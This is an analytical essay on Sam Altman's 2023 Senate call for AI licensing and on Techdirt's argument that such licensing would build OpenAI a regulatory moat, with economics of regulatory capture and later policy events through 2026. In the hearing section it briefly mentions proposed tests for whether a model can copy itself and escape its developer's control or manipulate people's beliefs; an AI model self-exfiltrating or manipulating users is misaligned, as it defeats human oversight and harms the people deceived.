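# Techdirt on Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony and AI licensing as regulatory capture

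## What Altman asked the Senate for in May 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that developers of the most capable AI models should need a government licence. The technology-policy site Techdirt responded the following week that such a licence would protect OpenAI from its rivals. People have since debated whether AI companies ask for regulation to limit competition.

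Critics usually call this regulatory capture. Strictly, capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Most people in the AI debate use the term more loosely, to mean that incumbents (firms already established in a market) obtain rules that keep new entrants out. A writer at Econlib, a free-market economics site, used this looser sense to argue that OpenAI could "reduce the number of firms entering the market by government fiat." This can happen without a corrupt or compliant official, because complying with any rule takes tests, audits, lawyers and time, which a large company can bear more easily than a small one.

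A regulatory moat is a lasting advantage, created by law, that protects a company from competitors. Under a licensing regime, developers need government permission to train or release certain AI models, and the government can later withdraw it. The rivals people mostly have in mind are developers of open-weight models. These developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, so that anyone can download and run it. In 2023 most people called such models "open source". In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) explained that OpenAI, by contrast, shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft and offered everyone else access as a service, in part to protect its intellectual property.

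The accusation is that Altman asked for a licence because it would hold back OpenAI's rivals, and that a licence would hold them back whatever his motive. Evidence for one claim doesn't settle the other, because someone can sincerely ask for a rule that happens to enrich his company, or ask out of self-interest for a rule that does nothing for it.

### The written request

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 before the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, about six months after ChatGPT came out. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists two other witnesses: Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of current AI. No company known for open-weight models testified, though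 Stability AI, which published such models, sent a letter for the record.

The mood was friendly and slightly bemused. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he couldn't recall large corporations coming before the senators to "plead with us to regulate them."

Altman's written requests were fairly modest. He wrote that the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities," along with incentives to comply. Registration would require developers to tell the government about a model, but not to wait for approval as they would for a licence. He also wanted companies to have their models tested before release, by outside testers as well as their own, and to publish the results. He proposed that a broad range of experts write and update the safety standards, and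 that policymakers examine some form of international oversight. His written testimony did not include a request for a new American agency.

His spoken opening was a little different. The government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements, he said. Registration had dropped out.

### How an agency came into it

The idea of an agency came up during questioning, when Durbin asked Marcus which existing part of the government could deal with the dangers the witnesses had described. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Marcus answered that several agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could respond in some ways. But he said the country probably needed a "Cabinet-level organization" because the risks were many and the field moved too fast for each agency to act separately. He also wanted an international body, which Altman supported, citing the International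 Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, then brought up nuclear power. He said you can't just build a nuclear plant; you need a licence, and a commission governs how you build it. When he asked whether AI tools should need a licence too, Altman said, "Yes. We've been calling for this." Graham asked whether an agency more nimble than Congress would be the best way to do it, and Altman replied, "We'd be enthusiastic about that." Altman also agreed with Graham that the agency should be able to put a company out of business by taking away its licence.

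The fullest version of the proposal came in reply to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who asked each witness to name, in plain English, two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman gave three:

1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities," could take the licence away, and would ensure compliance with safety standards.
2. Those standards would centre on dangerous capabilities, with specific tests that a model must pass before release. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto computers outside its developer's control.
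3. Independent experts, from outside both the company and the agency, would audit whether a model met the standards.

Others at the hearing suggested an agency before Altman did, and he readily took up the idea. News reports left out that order. Cheddar, a news outlet, reported that Altman "proposed the formation of a U.S. or global agency" to license the most powerful systems. That fairly describes what he told Kennedy, but it goes further than the request in his written testimony, and his critics responded to the stronger version. An Econlib article, for instance, took the proposal from a New York Times report that began with the licensing agency.

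The difference between registration and licensing matters for the capture argument because registration might only require some paperwork from a small developer, whereas a licensing agency could refuse it permission. Companies can also capture an agency in the strict sense of the term. When Senator Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman said "I love my current job" and offered to send recommendations of people who would be. This was a polite answer to a direct question, but a company helping to pick its own regulators is a clear example of what people fear from capture.

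In a written follow-up, Kennedy asked what Congress should weigh most when drafting AI laws. Altman began his reply of 22 June by saying that a wide range of existing laws already applied to AI, including OpenAI's products (Altman, 2023, *Questions for the Record*).

### Where the line would fall

Altman attached several limits to the proposal. When Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she couldn't picture a licensing scheme for a technology so vast, Altman replied that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today." He had in mind licensing AI as it approaches artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and he wasn't sure how long that would take.

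Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed him for a definition: what exactly would the law cover? The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript has Altman offering two ways to draw the line. The easiest would be a compute threshold, a legal line set by the amount of computation that goes into training a model. A developer can estimate that figure before training starts, which makes the rule simple to apply, but computation is only a stand-in for what a model can do. As researchers find more efficient algorithms, the same amount of computation yields a more capable model, and Altman said the line would then have to come down. (A falling line would reach smaller developers over time, though he didn't say so.)

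Altman preferred a capability threshold, a line set by what a model can do, which he said was harder but more accurate. When Ossoff asked for examples, Altman would rather have followed up later, but he named two: a model that could help create novel biological agents, and one that can persuade or manipulate people and change their beliefs.

The persuasion example is hard to reconcile with what Altman had told Hirono. Earlier in the hearing he had called the models' ability to manipulate and persuade one of his areas of greatest concern, with an election coming the next year. Marcus had cited a study in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. If models could already do this in 2023, a licensing rule with a persuasion threshold would have applied to them, and quite possibly to small open-weight models too. That would depend on where the threshold was set, and Altman gave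 no figure.

Altman told Senator Ossoff that a new law should not stop smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at smaller scale. He said they could continue under "a different framework," but he didn't promise them a complete exemption, since a smaller model can still do great harm.

Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who favoured an agency, asked Altman about its perils. Altman first said that it might slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress." This worry was central to his next appearance before Congress, two years later (Fortune, 2025). He also warned of a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't," and said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Altman had therefore described to the Senate how regulation can favour large firms, and asked senators to avoid it, a week before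 Techdirt's article.

The exemption would depend on the model, not on the size of the company. Small firms and open projects could build models below the threshold without a licence, but would need one once they had a model that could compete with OpenAI's best. This would hurt competition, but it's hard to see how a rule aimed at dangerous capabilities could avoid it, because a model that can help someone make a new pathogen is no safer when its developer is small.

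OpenAI repeated the exemption later that month in a statement by Altman and two co-authors. Joanna Bryson's *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation* (2023) quoted their view that models below a significant threshold should be exempt from "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits." Bryson thought this showed that Altman was hostile to regulation in general while asking governments to help OpenAI and its backers keep a market they had cornered. She objected that the exemption left too much unregulated, which is nearly the opposite of the worry that licences would stifle small developers.

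### Worries about competition in the room

Right after Altman answered Welch at the hearing, Marcus added regulatory capture by name to the list of perils. He said the government might appear to act while nothing really happened, and that the burden might be so heavy "that only the big players can do it." Marcus had just backed an agency and still backed it, and he said he fully agreed with everything Altman had said.

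Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was concerned about regulatory capture in the strict sense. He said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate." He proposed instead giving people a new federal right to sue AI companies. Altman thought people could already sue, though he agreed that clearer laws would be good. Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more. Unlike licensing, a right to sue would not require new companies to get permission to operate, but a large company can survive lawsuits that would put a small one out of business.

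In a passage about monopoly in the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Blumenthal warned that "rules can enable the big guys to get bigger" and shut out competition. He also said Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

IBM wanted something different from OpenAI. Its witness, Montgomery, argued for what she called precision regulation, which meant regulating particular uses of AI, most strictly where the risk to people is greatest, rather than the technology itself. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, she said "I don't think so," though some tools might need a licence. She argued that existing regulators could act faster on present harms because they already had authority in their own fields. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, pointed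 out that those regulators lacked resources and powers, and she agreed. When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, later asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency to monitor AI, she answered "Oh, absolutely." Hirono raised another problem, that tools are hard to sort by use when the same one can write a joke or help with election fraud. Still, IBM was a large incumbent at the same hearing, and it did not ask for a general licence.

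Booker led the longest exchange about market power. He found it "terrifying" how few companies controlled so much, noted that Microsoft backed OpenAI while Google backed Anthropic, another leading AI developer, and asked whether Altman was worried. Altman expected many people to build models but only a small number of providers to be at the leading edge, and he saw "benefits and danger" in that. The benefit was that the authorities would have fewer companies to monitor. He also thought consumers needed a choice, and that the field had enough value to give them one.

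When Booker returned to the subject, Altman said the frontier would stay small "just because of the resources required." If he was right, a licence that applied only at the frontier would exclude few companies that the cost of training hadn't already excluded. The licence would matter much more if that cost fell, or if someone else was willing to pay it and give the weights away. Altman also answered that OpenAI was spreading the technology by selling access to its models, so that thousands of new products could run on them. But a business built on those models is a customer of OpenAI, and not much of a check on it. He did mention startups creating their own models, and asked that any new agency "preserve that fire."

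There was less evidence about Altman's motive. Kennedy asked him whether he made a lot of money. "I'm paid enough for health insurance," Altman replied. "I have no equity in OpenAI." If true, that removes the plainest financial reason for wanting to shield OpenAI from competition. But a chief executive can want his company to win without owning shares in it, and OpenAI had investors to satisfy, including Microsoft, even if it capped their profits. Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about the dangers was "very apparent physically." He may have been sincere, and someone who fears powerful AI may well ask for licensing, but OpenAI's competitors would need a licence whatever his motive.

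## Techdirt's argument that a licence would protect OpenAI

*Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat*, a short Techdirt opinion piece, discussed Altman's testimony the week after the hearing. Techdirt, which Mike Masnick founded and edits, covers technology law and policy, usually favouring open technology and new competitors.

### From a leaked memo to a moat

Techdirt recalled that a few years earlier, most people had assumed only Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft had enough data and computing power to lead in AI. By the end of 2022, new companies had shown otherwise, and many were releasing their models openly.

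Techdirt's main evidence was a leaked memo, *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, which it quoted from a report by Fortune (2023). Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, had circulated the memo inside the company in early April 2023, and it became public a month later. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI was in a position to win, because open-source developers were "lapping us." He wrote that they were doing things with $100 and a model of 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters.

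Techdirt thought it was fairly common for executives to plead for regulation, though Durbin had told the hearing he couldn't recall any doing so. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that he was open to more oversight, and cryptocurrency companies had asked for rules too. According to Techdirt, large companies that fear newcomers often want regulation because it locks in their position and will "saddle the smaller companies with impossible to meet compliance costs."

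Given the memo and this pattern, Techdirt found it easy to read Altman's testimony as a request for Congress to protect his company from open-source rivals. On this reading, the licence would be self-serving even if he presented it as a way to stop bad actors. Techdirt also cited a tweet by Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Delangue objected that requiring a licence to train models would "further concentrate power in the hands of a few." He had a business interest too, since a licence that discouraged open models would have left his platform with fewer of them.

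Techdirt accepted that people should think about what might go wrong and that some rules might be needed, but it asked readers to be a little sceptical of chief executives who beg for them. It used the word "moat" and never the phrase "regulatory capture." "Moat" suits the argument better, because Techdirt was worried for OpenAI's rivals and said nothing about a regulator coming to serve the industry.

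### Why a company might want a rule that costs it money

Economists had been working on this idea for decades. The classic statement is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and benefits most from it. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he didn't write "regulatory capture" either, though people now associate the idea with him.

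Stigler asked why an industry with political influence wouldn't simply ask for cash. His answer was that a subsidy attracts new firms, and the old firms then have to share it with them. Control over entry is worth more. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would seek it, and he gave examples of American agencies that decided who could operate:

- The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.
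- The federal insurer of bank deposits had used its powers to cut the entry of new commercial banks by 60%.
- The number of licensed long-distance trucking firms had fallen for decades while the freight they hauled grew enormously. More than 5,000 applications for new certificates still came in each year.

An AI agency that could refuse a licence would have the same kind of power.

Stigler also studied limits on the weight of trucks, which every American state had by the early 1930s. Heavy trucks damage roads, so the limits had a good public reason, but railways also wanted to hold back a new competitor. He found that states with better roads allowed heavier trucks, as the public reason would predict. So did states with many trucks on farms, and states where trains carried freight over longer distances and so lost less business to trucks. Together, these three factors explained about half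 of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. The same limit could protect both roads and railways, and you couldn't tell from its wording how much each purpose had shaped it.

Later economists have found Stigler's claim too sweeping, and a contributor to ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist (2022) summarised a milder version by Sam Peltzman, another economist in the same tradition, who pointed out that a rule can do some good for health or safety and still hurt competition. Drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, and a large firm can afford this far more easily than a small one. The American banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out of the market. Peltzman's version fits the licence better than Stigler's because it doesn't require anyone to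 show that the safety reasons are fake.

A company might ask for a rule that raises its own costs because the rule can still be profitable. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how, using the example of a market with one dominant firm and many small rivals. If something raises costs for all of them, such as a mandatory product standard, the small firms produce less or leave the market. Customers then have fewer alternatives, so the dominant firm can charge more.

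The dominant firm's profit is (*p* − *c*) × *x*, where *p* is its price, *c* is its average cost for each unit, and *x* is the number of units it sells. If it keeps selling the same number, it gains whenever the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost:

Δ*p* > Δ*c*

This can work even if the rivals stay in business, as long as they become more expensive or produce less. The dominant firm gains more when customers can't easily do without the product and when the rule costs the firm little. In *Cost-Raising Strategies*, Salop and Scheffman (1986) included lobbying for regulations that disadvantage rivals among the ways to raise their costs, and noted that a rule may cost one firm very little while its competitors' compliance costs soar.

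This theory explains when a company would gain from a rule, but not why a particular company asked for one. The central model in the 1986 paper also assumes that the dominant firm sets the rule itself, whereas Altman could only make suggestions to senators, who were free to write a rule he would have strongly opposed.

### An invented example

To illustrate the cost argument with made-up numbers, suppose that a licence costs every developer $2 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers. That is 0.2% of a $1 billion annual budget but 50% of a $4 million one, and a company with the smaller budget would probably give up.

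Suppose also that the large company has 50 million paying customers, so the licence costs it four cents per customer per year. If it keeps those customers, it profits from the licence once weaker competition lets it raise its yearly price by more than four cents.

If the licence exempted every developer that spends less than $100 million a year, the small company would pay nothing. A company just over that threshold would pay $2 million, or about 2% of its spending, which would be a nuisance but is unlikely to ruin it. A sensible exemption would therefore remove most of the objection about compliance costs, the only way Techdirt described in its own words that a licence would protect OpenAI.

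The rest of the objection is mostly about needing permission to release a model. An agency can decide slowly or refuse. A developer that spends $100 million training a model and then can't release it loses far more than the $2 million fee, and investors will know this before they invest. A large company with other products to sell can survive a refusal more easily.

Licensing would be harder on open-weight developers. Altman agreed at the hearing that the agency should be able to take a licence away. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply by switching the model off. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people all over the world may have copies that nobody can recall. An agency that wanted to keep its power to withdraw licences would therefore have good reason to forbid the open release of any model above the licensing threshold. This would shut out rich open-weight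 developers as well as poor ones, even if applying for a licence cost nothing.

The same fact is also the best safety argument for a strict licence. If an open model turns out to help people make biological weapons, nobody can recall it. Anyone who thinks such models are likely will think that preventing them is worth losing open competition at the frontier. Techdirt didn't consider this tradeoff because it didn't take the danger very seriously. It dismissed "AI Doomers" as people telling fanciful stories, and preferred to talk about the harm that badly designed algorithms were already doing.

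The exemption in the example depends on spending, but Altman preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. Under his version, the $4 million company would lose its exemption once its model reached that threshold, and would again have to pay half its budget. How often that would happen depends on whether Sernau was right about how much small developers could do with little money.

### Where the argument is weak

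Sernau's memo was one employee's opinion. Patel and Ahmad (2023), who published it for the consulting firm SemiAnalysis in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, told readers that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. Techdirt did not mention this disagreement, although the note stood above the memo itself, and treated the memo as confirming what it already believed. TechYes reported that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, later said in an interview that he thought the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions.

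The memo is also weaker evidence about small companies than it looks. The leading open model it relied on was LLaMA, which leaked in early March 2023 and came from Meta, one of the four giants expected to dominate. Open-source developers had done impressive things cheaply, but they were partly working with a model that Meta had paid to train. The memo also records the view of a Google engineer, not Altman's. Altman told the senators that the cost of training would keep the number of leading developers small, and if he believed that, he had less reason to want protection from competitors.

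Techdirt conflated Altman's motive with the effect of a licence. Calling the request self-serving might just mean that OpenAI would benefit. But Techdirt concluded that the chief executives probably "really just want Congress to build them a moat," which is a claim about motive. Its evidence was that large companies often behave this way.

Techdirt also called Altman "very smart and very thoughtful" but doubted that he fully recognised the policy implications of his proposal. If he hadn't noticed that a licence would hurt open-source rivals, he can't have asked for one in order to hurt them. Techdirt added that he would never admit to wanting a moat. That may be true, but he wouldn't admit to it if he didn't want one either, so his silence doesn't prove that he did.

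Techdirt took most of its account of the hearing from a New Yorker article, *Congress Really Wants to Regulate A.I* (Halpern, 2023). The article supplied the comparison with Zuckerberg, the description of the licence, Delangue's tweet, and the judgement that a licence would put OpenAI well ahead while constraining newer companies. Halpern was milder than Techdirt, and thought a licensing agency was not a bad idea on its face, though it could be a self-serving one.

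Techdirt's quotation about Zuckerberg ended just before Halpern's statement that Facebook was then paying lobbyists millions of dollars a year to stave off regulation. That detail is awkward for Techdirt's theory that large companies secretly welcome rules and only pretend to worry about them, because Facebook seems to have welcomed rules in public and fought them in private. A company might fight rules that would hurt it and support ones that would hurt its rivals, but Techdirt would have needed to show which rules Facebook was fighting. The cryptocurrency example has a similar problem. One reader commented under the article that cryptocurrency companies wanted new rules so they could pretend the old ones had never applied to them.

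The most important omission is Altman's request for exemptions. He asked the senators not to burden smaller companies and open-source projects, and warned that regulation could do so. Neither Halpern nor Techdirt mentioned this. The request doesn't defeat Techdirt's argument, but a reader who knew about it would have asked who would be exempt and whether that would later change.

Techdirt's case is also strongest here, because Altman wouldn't be the one to set the threshold for an exemption. He had told the senators that licensing was not for the models of 2023. But later that year, Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the hearing, published a one-page framework for a law. According to Understanding AI's *Regulating AI won't be easy*, companies would have to register with a new agency before developing "sophisticated general-purpose AI models." The senators hadn't defined "sophisticated," but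 their example was GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling.

Even a fixed capability threshold for licensing will cover more developers over time. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that training the best model in the world is enormously expensive, but training one just as good six months later is cheap. If so, open-weight developers will reach any fixed level of capability not long after the leaders do. An exemption for open models below the 2023 frontier would then protect those models only until they were good enough to compete with the products OpenAI was selling in 2023.

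Lawmakers could raise the threshold as models improve and as they learn which ones are harmless. Stigler's finding that politics often favours small firms gives some reason to think they might. When the American government handed out quotas for importing oil in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest got only 3.8%. But those refineries already existed and had representatives in Congress, while a company not yet founded has no one to lobby for a higher threshold.

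### What Techdirt wrote in 2026

Techdirt returned to the subject when the federal government started to decide which models companies could release. In *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026), it complained that intelligence agencies might get the power to approve or reject new models. It compared this unfavourably with the voluntary tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to under President Biden, which it called "incredibly light touch." Those tests weren't its preferred policy, but it could accept government testing so long as the government had no power to block models.

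By late June the government was using that power. Masnick wrote in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) that it had forced Anthropic to turn off two of its models and made OpenAI limit the release of another. He quoted Dean Ball, who had written the administration's original AI policy and now described its testing programme as in effect a licensing regime. Ball objected that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

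Masnick's own objection had changed since the 2023 article. He was now mostly concerned with political access, and with a president and his business allies picking winners and losers. He didn't discuss what these events meant for the argument about moats. They fit it poorly, because the first companies to suffer under something like a licence were OpenAI and its closest rival, which were supposed to benefit. But when nobody knows the requirements, companies with access to the White House have an advantage, and those companies are rarely small.

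That June, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, applied the older argument about costs to a California bill that would make AI developers list the copyrighted works they train on. He argued on Techdirt that compiling such a list was impossible in practice and that the bill would lock in the power of the largest AI companies. This version of the argument doesn't depend on anyone having asked for the rule in bad faith, or on an AI company having asked for it.

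Masnick returned most fully to the 2023 argument a month later, in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). The Trump administration had been considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and Nvidia had organised a letter opposing them. OpenAI signed it a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban and rejected the accusation that he was shielding his business from competition. Techdirt now suspected Anthropic of wanting protection from competition, while OpenAI had signed a letter defending the open models it had supposedly wanted to keep out.

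This time Masnick took the proposals one by one. Amodei wanted tighter controls on exports of AI chips. Techdirt thought these controls had their own problems but at least weren't aimed at a rival way of doing business. Masnick was harshest about Amodei's proposed crackdown on large-scale distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He argued that if the government tests every capable model before release, it will find the dangerous ones however their developers made them, so a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors.

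That's a good test, since it checks whether the safety reason would still justify the rule if competition weren't a factor. But Masnick didn't quite apply it to Amodei's reason. Amodei worried that distillation helps China get around limits on chips and nearly catch up with the United States. American testing before release wouldn't remove that worry, because it wouldn't stop the Chinese government from using a model at home. One can still doubt that the worry justifies a crackdown.

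Amodei's third proposal was the closest to what Altman had asked for in 2023. It would require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, including Anthropic's own. In his statement for Anthropic, he said that capable models might let people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defences would take years, and that tests should settle such questions in advance. Masnick agreed that there were legitimate reasons for testing, but thought a legal requirement could become an expensive box-ticking exercise that only the largest companies could afford, and so "can also create its own moat." This claim is more careful than the one from 2023, because it concerns the rule's effects and allows that the rule might be worth having. He still didn't estimate what the tests would cost, or say whether Amodei's exemption for less capable models would be enough to protect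 small developers.

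## How the argument spread and was answered, 2023 to 2025

Others had accused OpenAI of wanting a moat before Techdirt did. Marcus had raised regulatory capture at the hearing, and the next day the economist Joshua Gans wrote that a licence looked like a good way to "dig and fill a moat with crocodiles." Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, published *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI* the same week.

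Techdirt's article seems to have done little to spread the idea. When the technology blogger John Gruber (2023) concluded in June that Altman was building a regulatory moat, he credited the leaked Google memo. The academics and the former official who later wrote the fullest criticisms of licensing didn't mention Techdirt either.

### Arguments against licensing

Gans described another way a licence could protect OpenAI, which Techdirt had missed. A startup with a successful model could go through the licensing process, with its risks and delays, or sell itself to a company that already had a licence. Because going through licensing is so unattractive, the buyer could probably get a good price. Gans thought something similar had happened in biotechnology, where drug approval gives large pharmaceutical companies an advantage over startups. On this account, many AI startups might survive, but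 few would grow into rivals.

He preferred that developers register their models and pay for any harm they caused. Liability works less well for the dangers Altman had described, such as a pandemic, because no startup could pay for the damage.

The free-market critics wanted less regulation. Americans for Prosperity argued that existing laws already covered AI, and pointed to a joint statement in which four federal agencies promised to enforce the laws they already had. It also worried that officials would use licences to punish companies whose politics they disliked, and asked whether a conservative search engine would get a licence for its chatbot. Exempting small firms below a threshold wouldn't address this concern, because officials would still have power over every company above it.

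Americans for Prosperity also objected to thresholds, arguing that a startup would have no incentive to grow past the size at which the rules began. This is a good reply to Altman's promise to spare small developers, but it is overstated, because a company will stay small only if the licence costs more than the growth is worth.

Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro made the economic complaint most sharply, in an Econlib article published after OpenAI's 2024 deal with Apple. They argued that profits from keeping competitors out destroy value, though they did not object to OpenAI profiting from better models or from putting ChatGPT on iPhones, since both create something useful. But their evidence that Altman wanted to profit by keeping competitors out was that OpenAI had investors who expected a return, which is true of nearly every company that has supported or opposed a regulation.

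Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, recalled in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that he had overseen more than three million licences to use the airwaves. The government had attached conditions to broadcasting licences to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. Over time the industry got those conditions weakened or removed, and the licences came to protect the businesses that held them. This is regulatory capture in the strict sense, and few other critics of Altman's proposal offered an example from an agency they had run.

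Wheeler also doubted that licences would work. The FCC had to hunt for pirate radio stations, including one that was just a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expected free open models to make "pirate AI" similarly easy to set up.

Still, Wheeler called Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea." He wanted the new agency and safety standards that applied to everyone, but no licence. His model was the FCC's treatment of Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal and so had to meet the same standards as any other device. This may be fairer than a licence, but it still has the competition problem. Salop and Scheffman's own example of that problem was a mandatory product standard, and Wheeler's version would apply to small developers whom Altman would have exempted.

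In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing rule, so governments would have to watch data centres for large training runs. As training got cheaper, they would have to watch more of them. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard had become 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then one of the best open language models, had needed 384 chips for 60 days. At the rental prices they quoted, that comes to between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, but they put the real cost below $1 million because bulk buyers pay less. They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most.

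They also thought concentration was itself dangerous. If thousands of apps run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, one person may be rejected everywhere. Techdirt had worried about concentration because it hurts competitors. These risks give people who care mainly about safety a reason to dislike licences too.

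The two parts of their case are in tension, since a licence that developers can easily evade won't do much to concentrate the market. Both could be partly true if honest companies obeyed and criminals didn't, because the licence would then stop legitimate startups and miss the people it was meant for. But hiding a $1 million training run is much easier than hiding one at the frontier, where Altman wanted the licence to apply. A delay of a few years might also be worthwhile if people used it to prepare defences.

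In late 2023 the accusation became harsher. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI lab Google Brain and taught Altman at Stanford, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction." SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea," though he said he supported thoughtful regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also accused the leading labs of lobbying against open models. Meta was giving away its own models at the time, so it stood to lose from a licensing requirement that could benefit OpenAI.

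Techdirt had suggested that Altman was using safety as a cover for a commercial request. Ng claimed that companies were producing the fear itself. Ng's claim is much harder to believe, because many people who were afraid, or who wanted strict rules for other reasons, had nothing to gain from protecting OpenAI.

### Support from outside the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, had called for a six-month pause on training models bigger than GPT-4. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model, so the pause was unlikely to help the company. With Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, the institute then supported a federal licensing regime similar to Blumenthal and Hawley's. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the two groups argued that licensing should address harms AI was already causing as well as possible catastrophes.

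Margaret Mitchell was the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, whose chief executive had attacked licensing. She told The Verge that she could see the appeal of licensing individual developers who train models above some threshold. The licence would work a little like a medical licence, and developers could keep it if they moved from a large company to a small one. She also said she generally didn't trust large technology companies to act in the public interest.

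Other academics wanted binding rules of a different kind, and their reasons for rejecting Altman's proposal did not depend on his being insincere. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Stanford HAI researchers doubted that a single AI regulator would work, because its powers would overlap with those of so many existing agencies. They instead recommended reporting of harmful incidents and outside audits overseen by the government. In *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell of Harvard examined the approval system for new drugs and found several reasons why a simple copy of it would suit frontier AI badly.

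Some critics thought the licence would require too little of OpenAI. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, told The Verge that it might become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that let a company point to its licence and escape real liability when something went wrong. Bryson, who had objected to OpenAI's exemption for smaller models, added that regulation often strengthens an industry. If they were right, the remedy for a self-serving proposal was a tougher rule, though Techdirt's readers might easily have concluded the opposite.

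Self-interest doesn't make a proposal wrong. A law requiring smoke alarms may save lives even though the companies that make them will profit. To show that licensing was a bad idea, critics had to show that the danger was small, that the licence wouldn't reduce it, or that the loss of competition would be worse. Kapoor and Narayanan tried to do this. Guesses about Altman's motives don't show any of these things, although they are a fair reason to check his claims more carefully.

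Defenders of licensing could also answer the objection about small developers by pointing to the exemption Altman had asked for. California lawmakers included such an exemption in a 2024 bill, which OpenAI opposed.

### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels and California

Before Altman testified, OpenAI had already lobbied against rules that would apply to it. A month after his testimony, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published documents that Time magazine had obtained from the European Commission. The EU was then writing its AI Act, which puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including human oversight and detailed records. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried that general-purpose models would fall into this category. In a seven-page paper sent that September, the company argued that its language model GPT-3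 was not in itself high-risk, though people could use it in high-risk ways.

The paper contained several specific requests:

- OpenAI wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have treated a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It thought a duty to label such content would be enough.
- It wanted to be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.
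- It wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check or writing job descriptions.

The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave OpenAI much of what it had asked for. It left out the amendment and gave powerful general models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, an advocacy group. OpenAI's influence on the outcome is less clear, because Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose models.

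People often cite this report as proof that Altman asked for regulation in public while OpenAI fought it in private, but OpenAI sent its paper eight months before the Senate hearing and before it had released ChatGPT. Its spokesperson told Perrigo that European policymakers had asked for comments on the draft, which had changed a lot since. Still, Altman was complaining about the AI Act in May 2023, the month he testified. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, and soon took the threat back.

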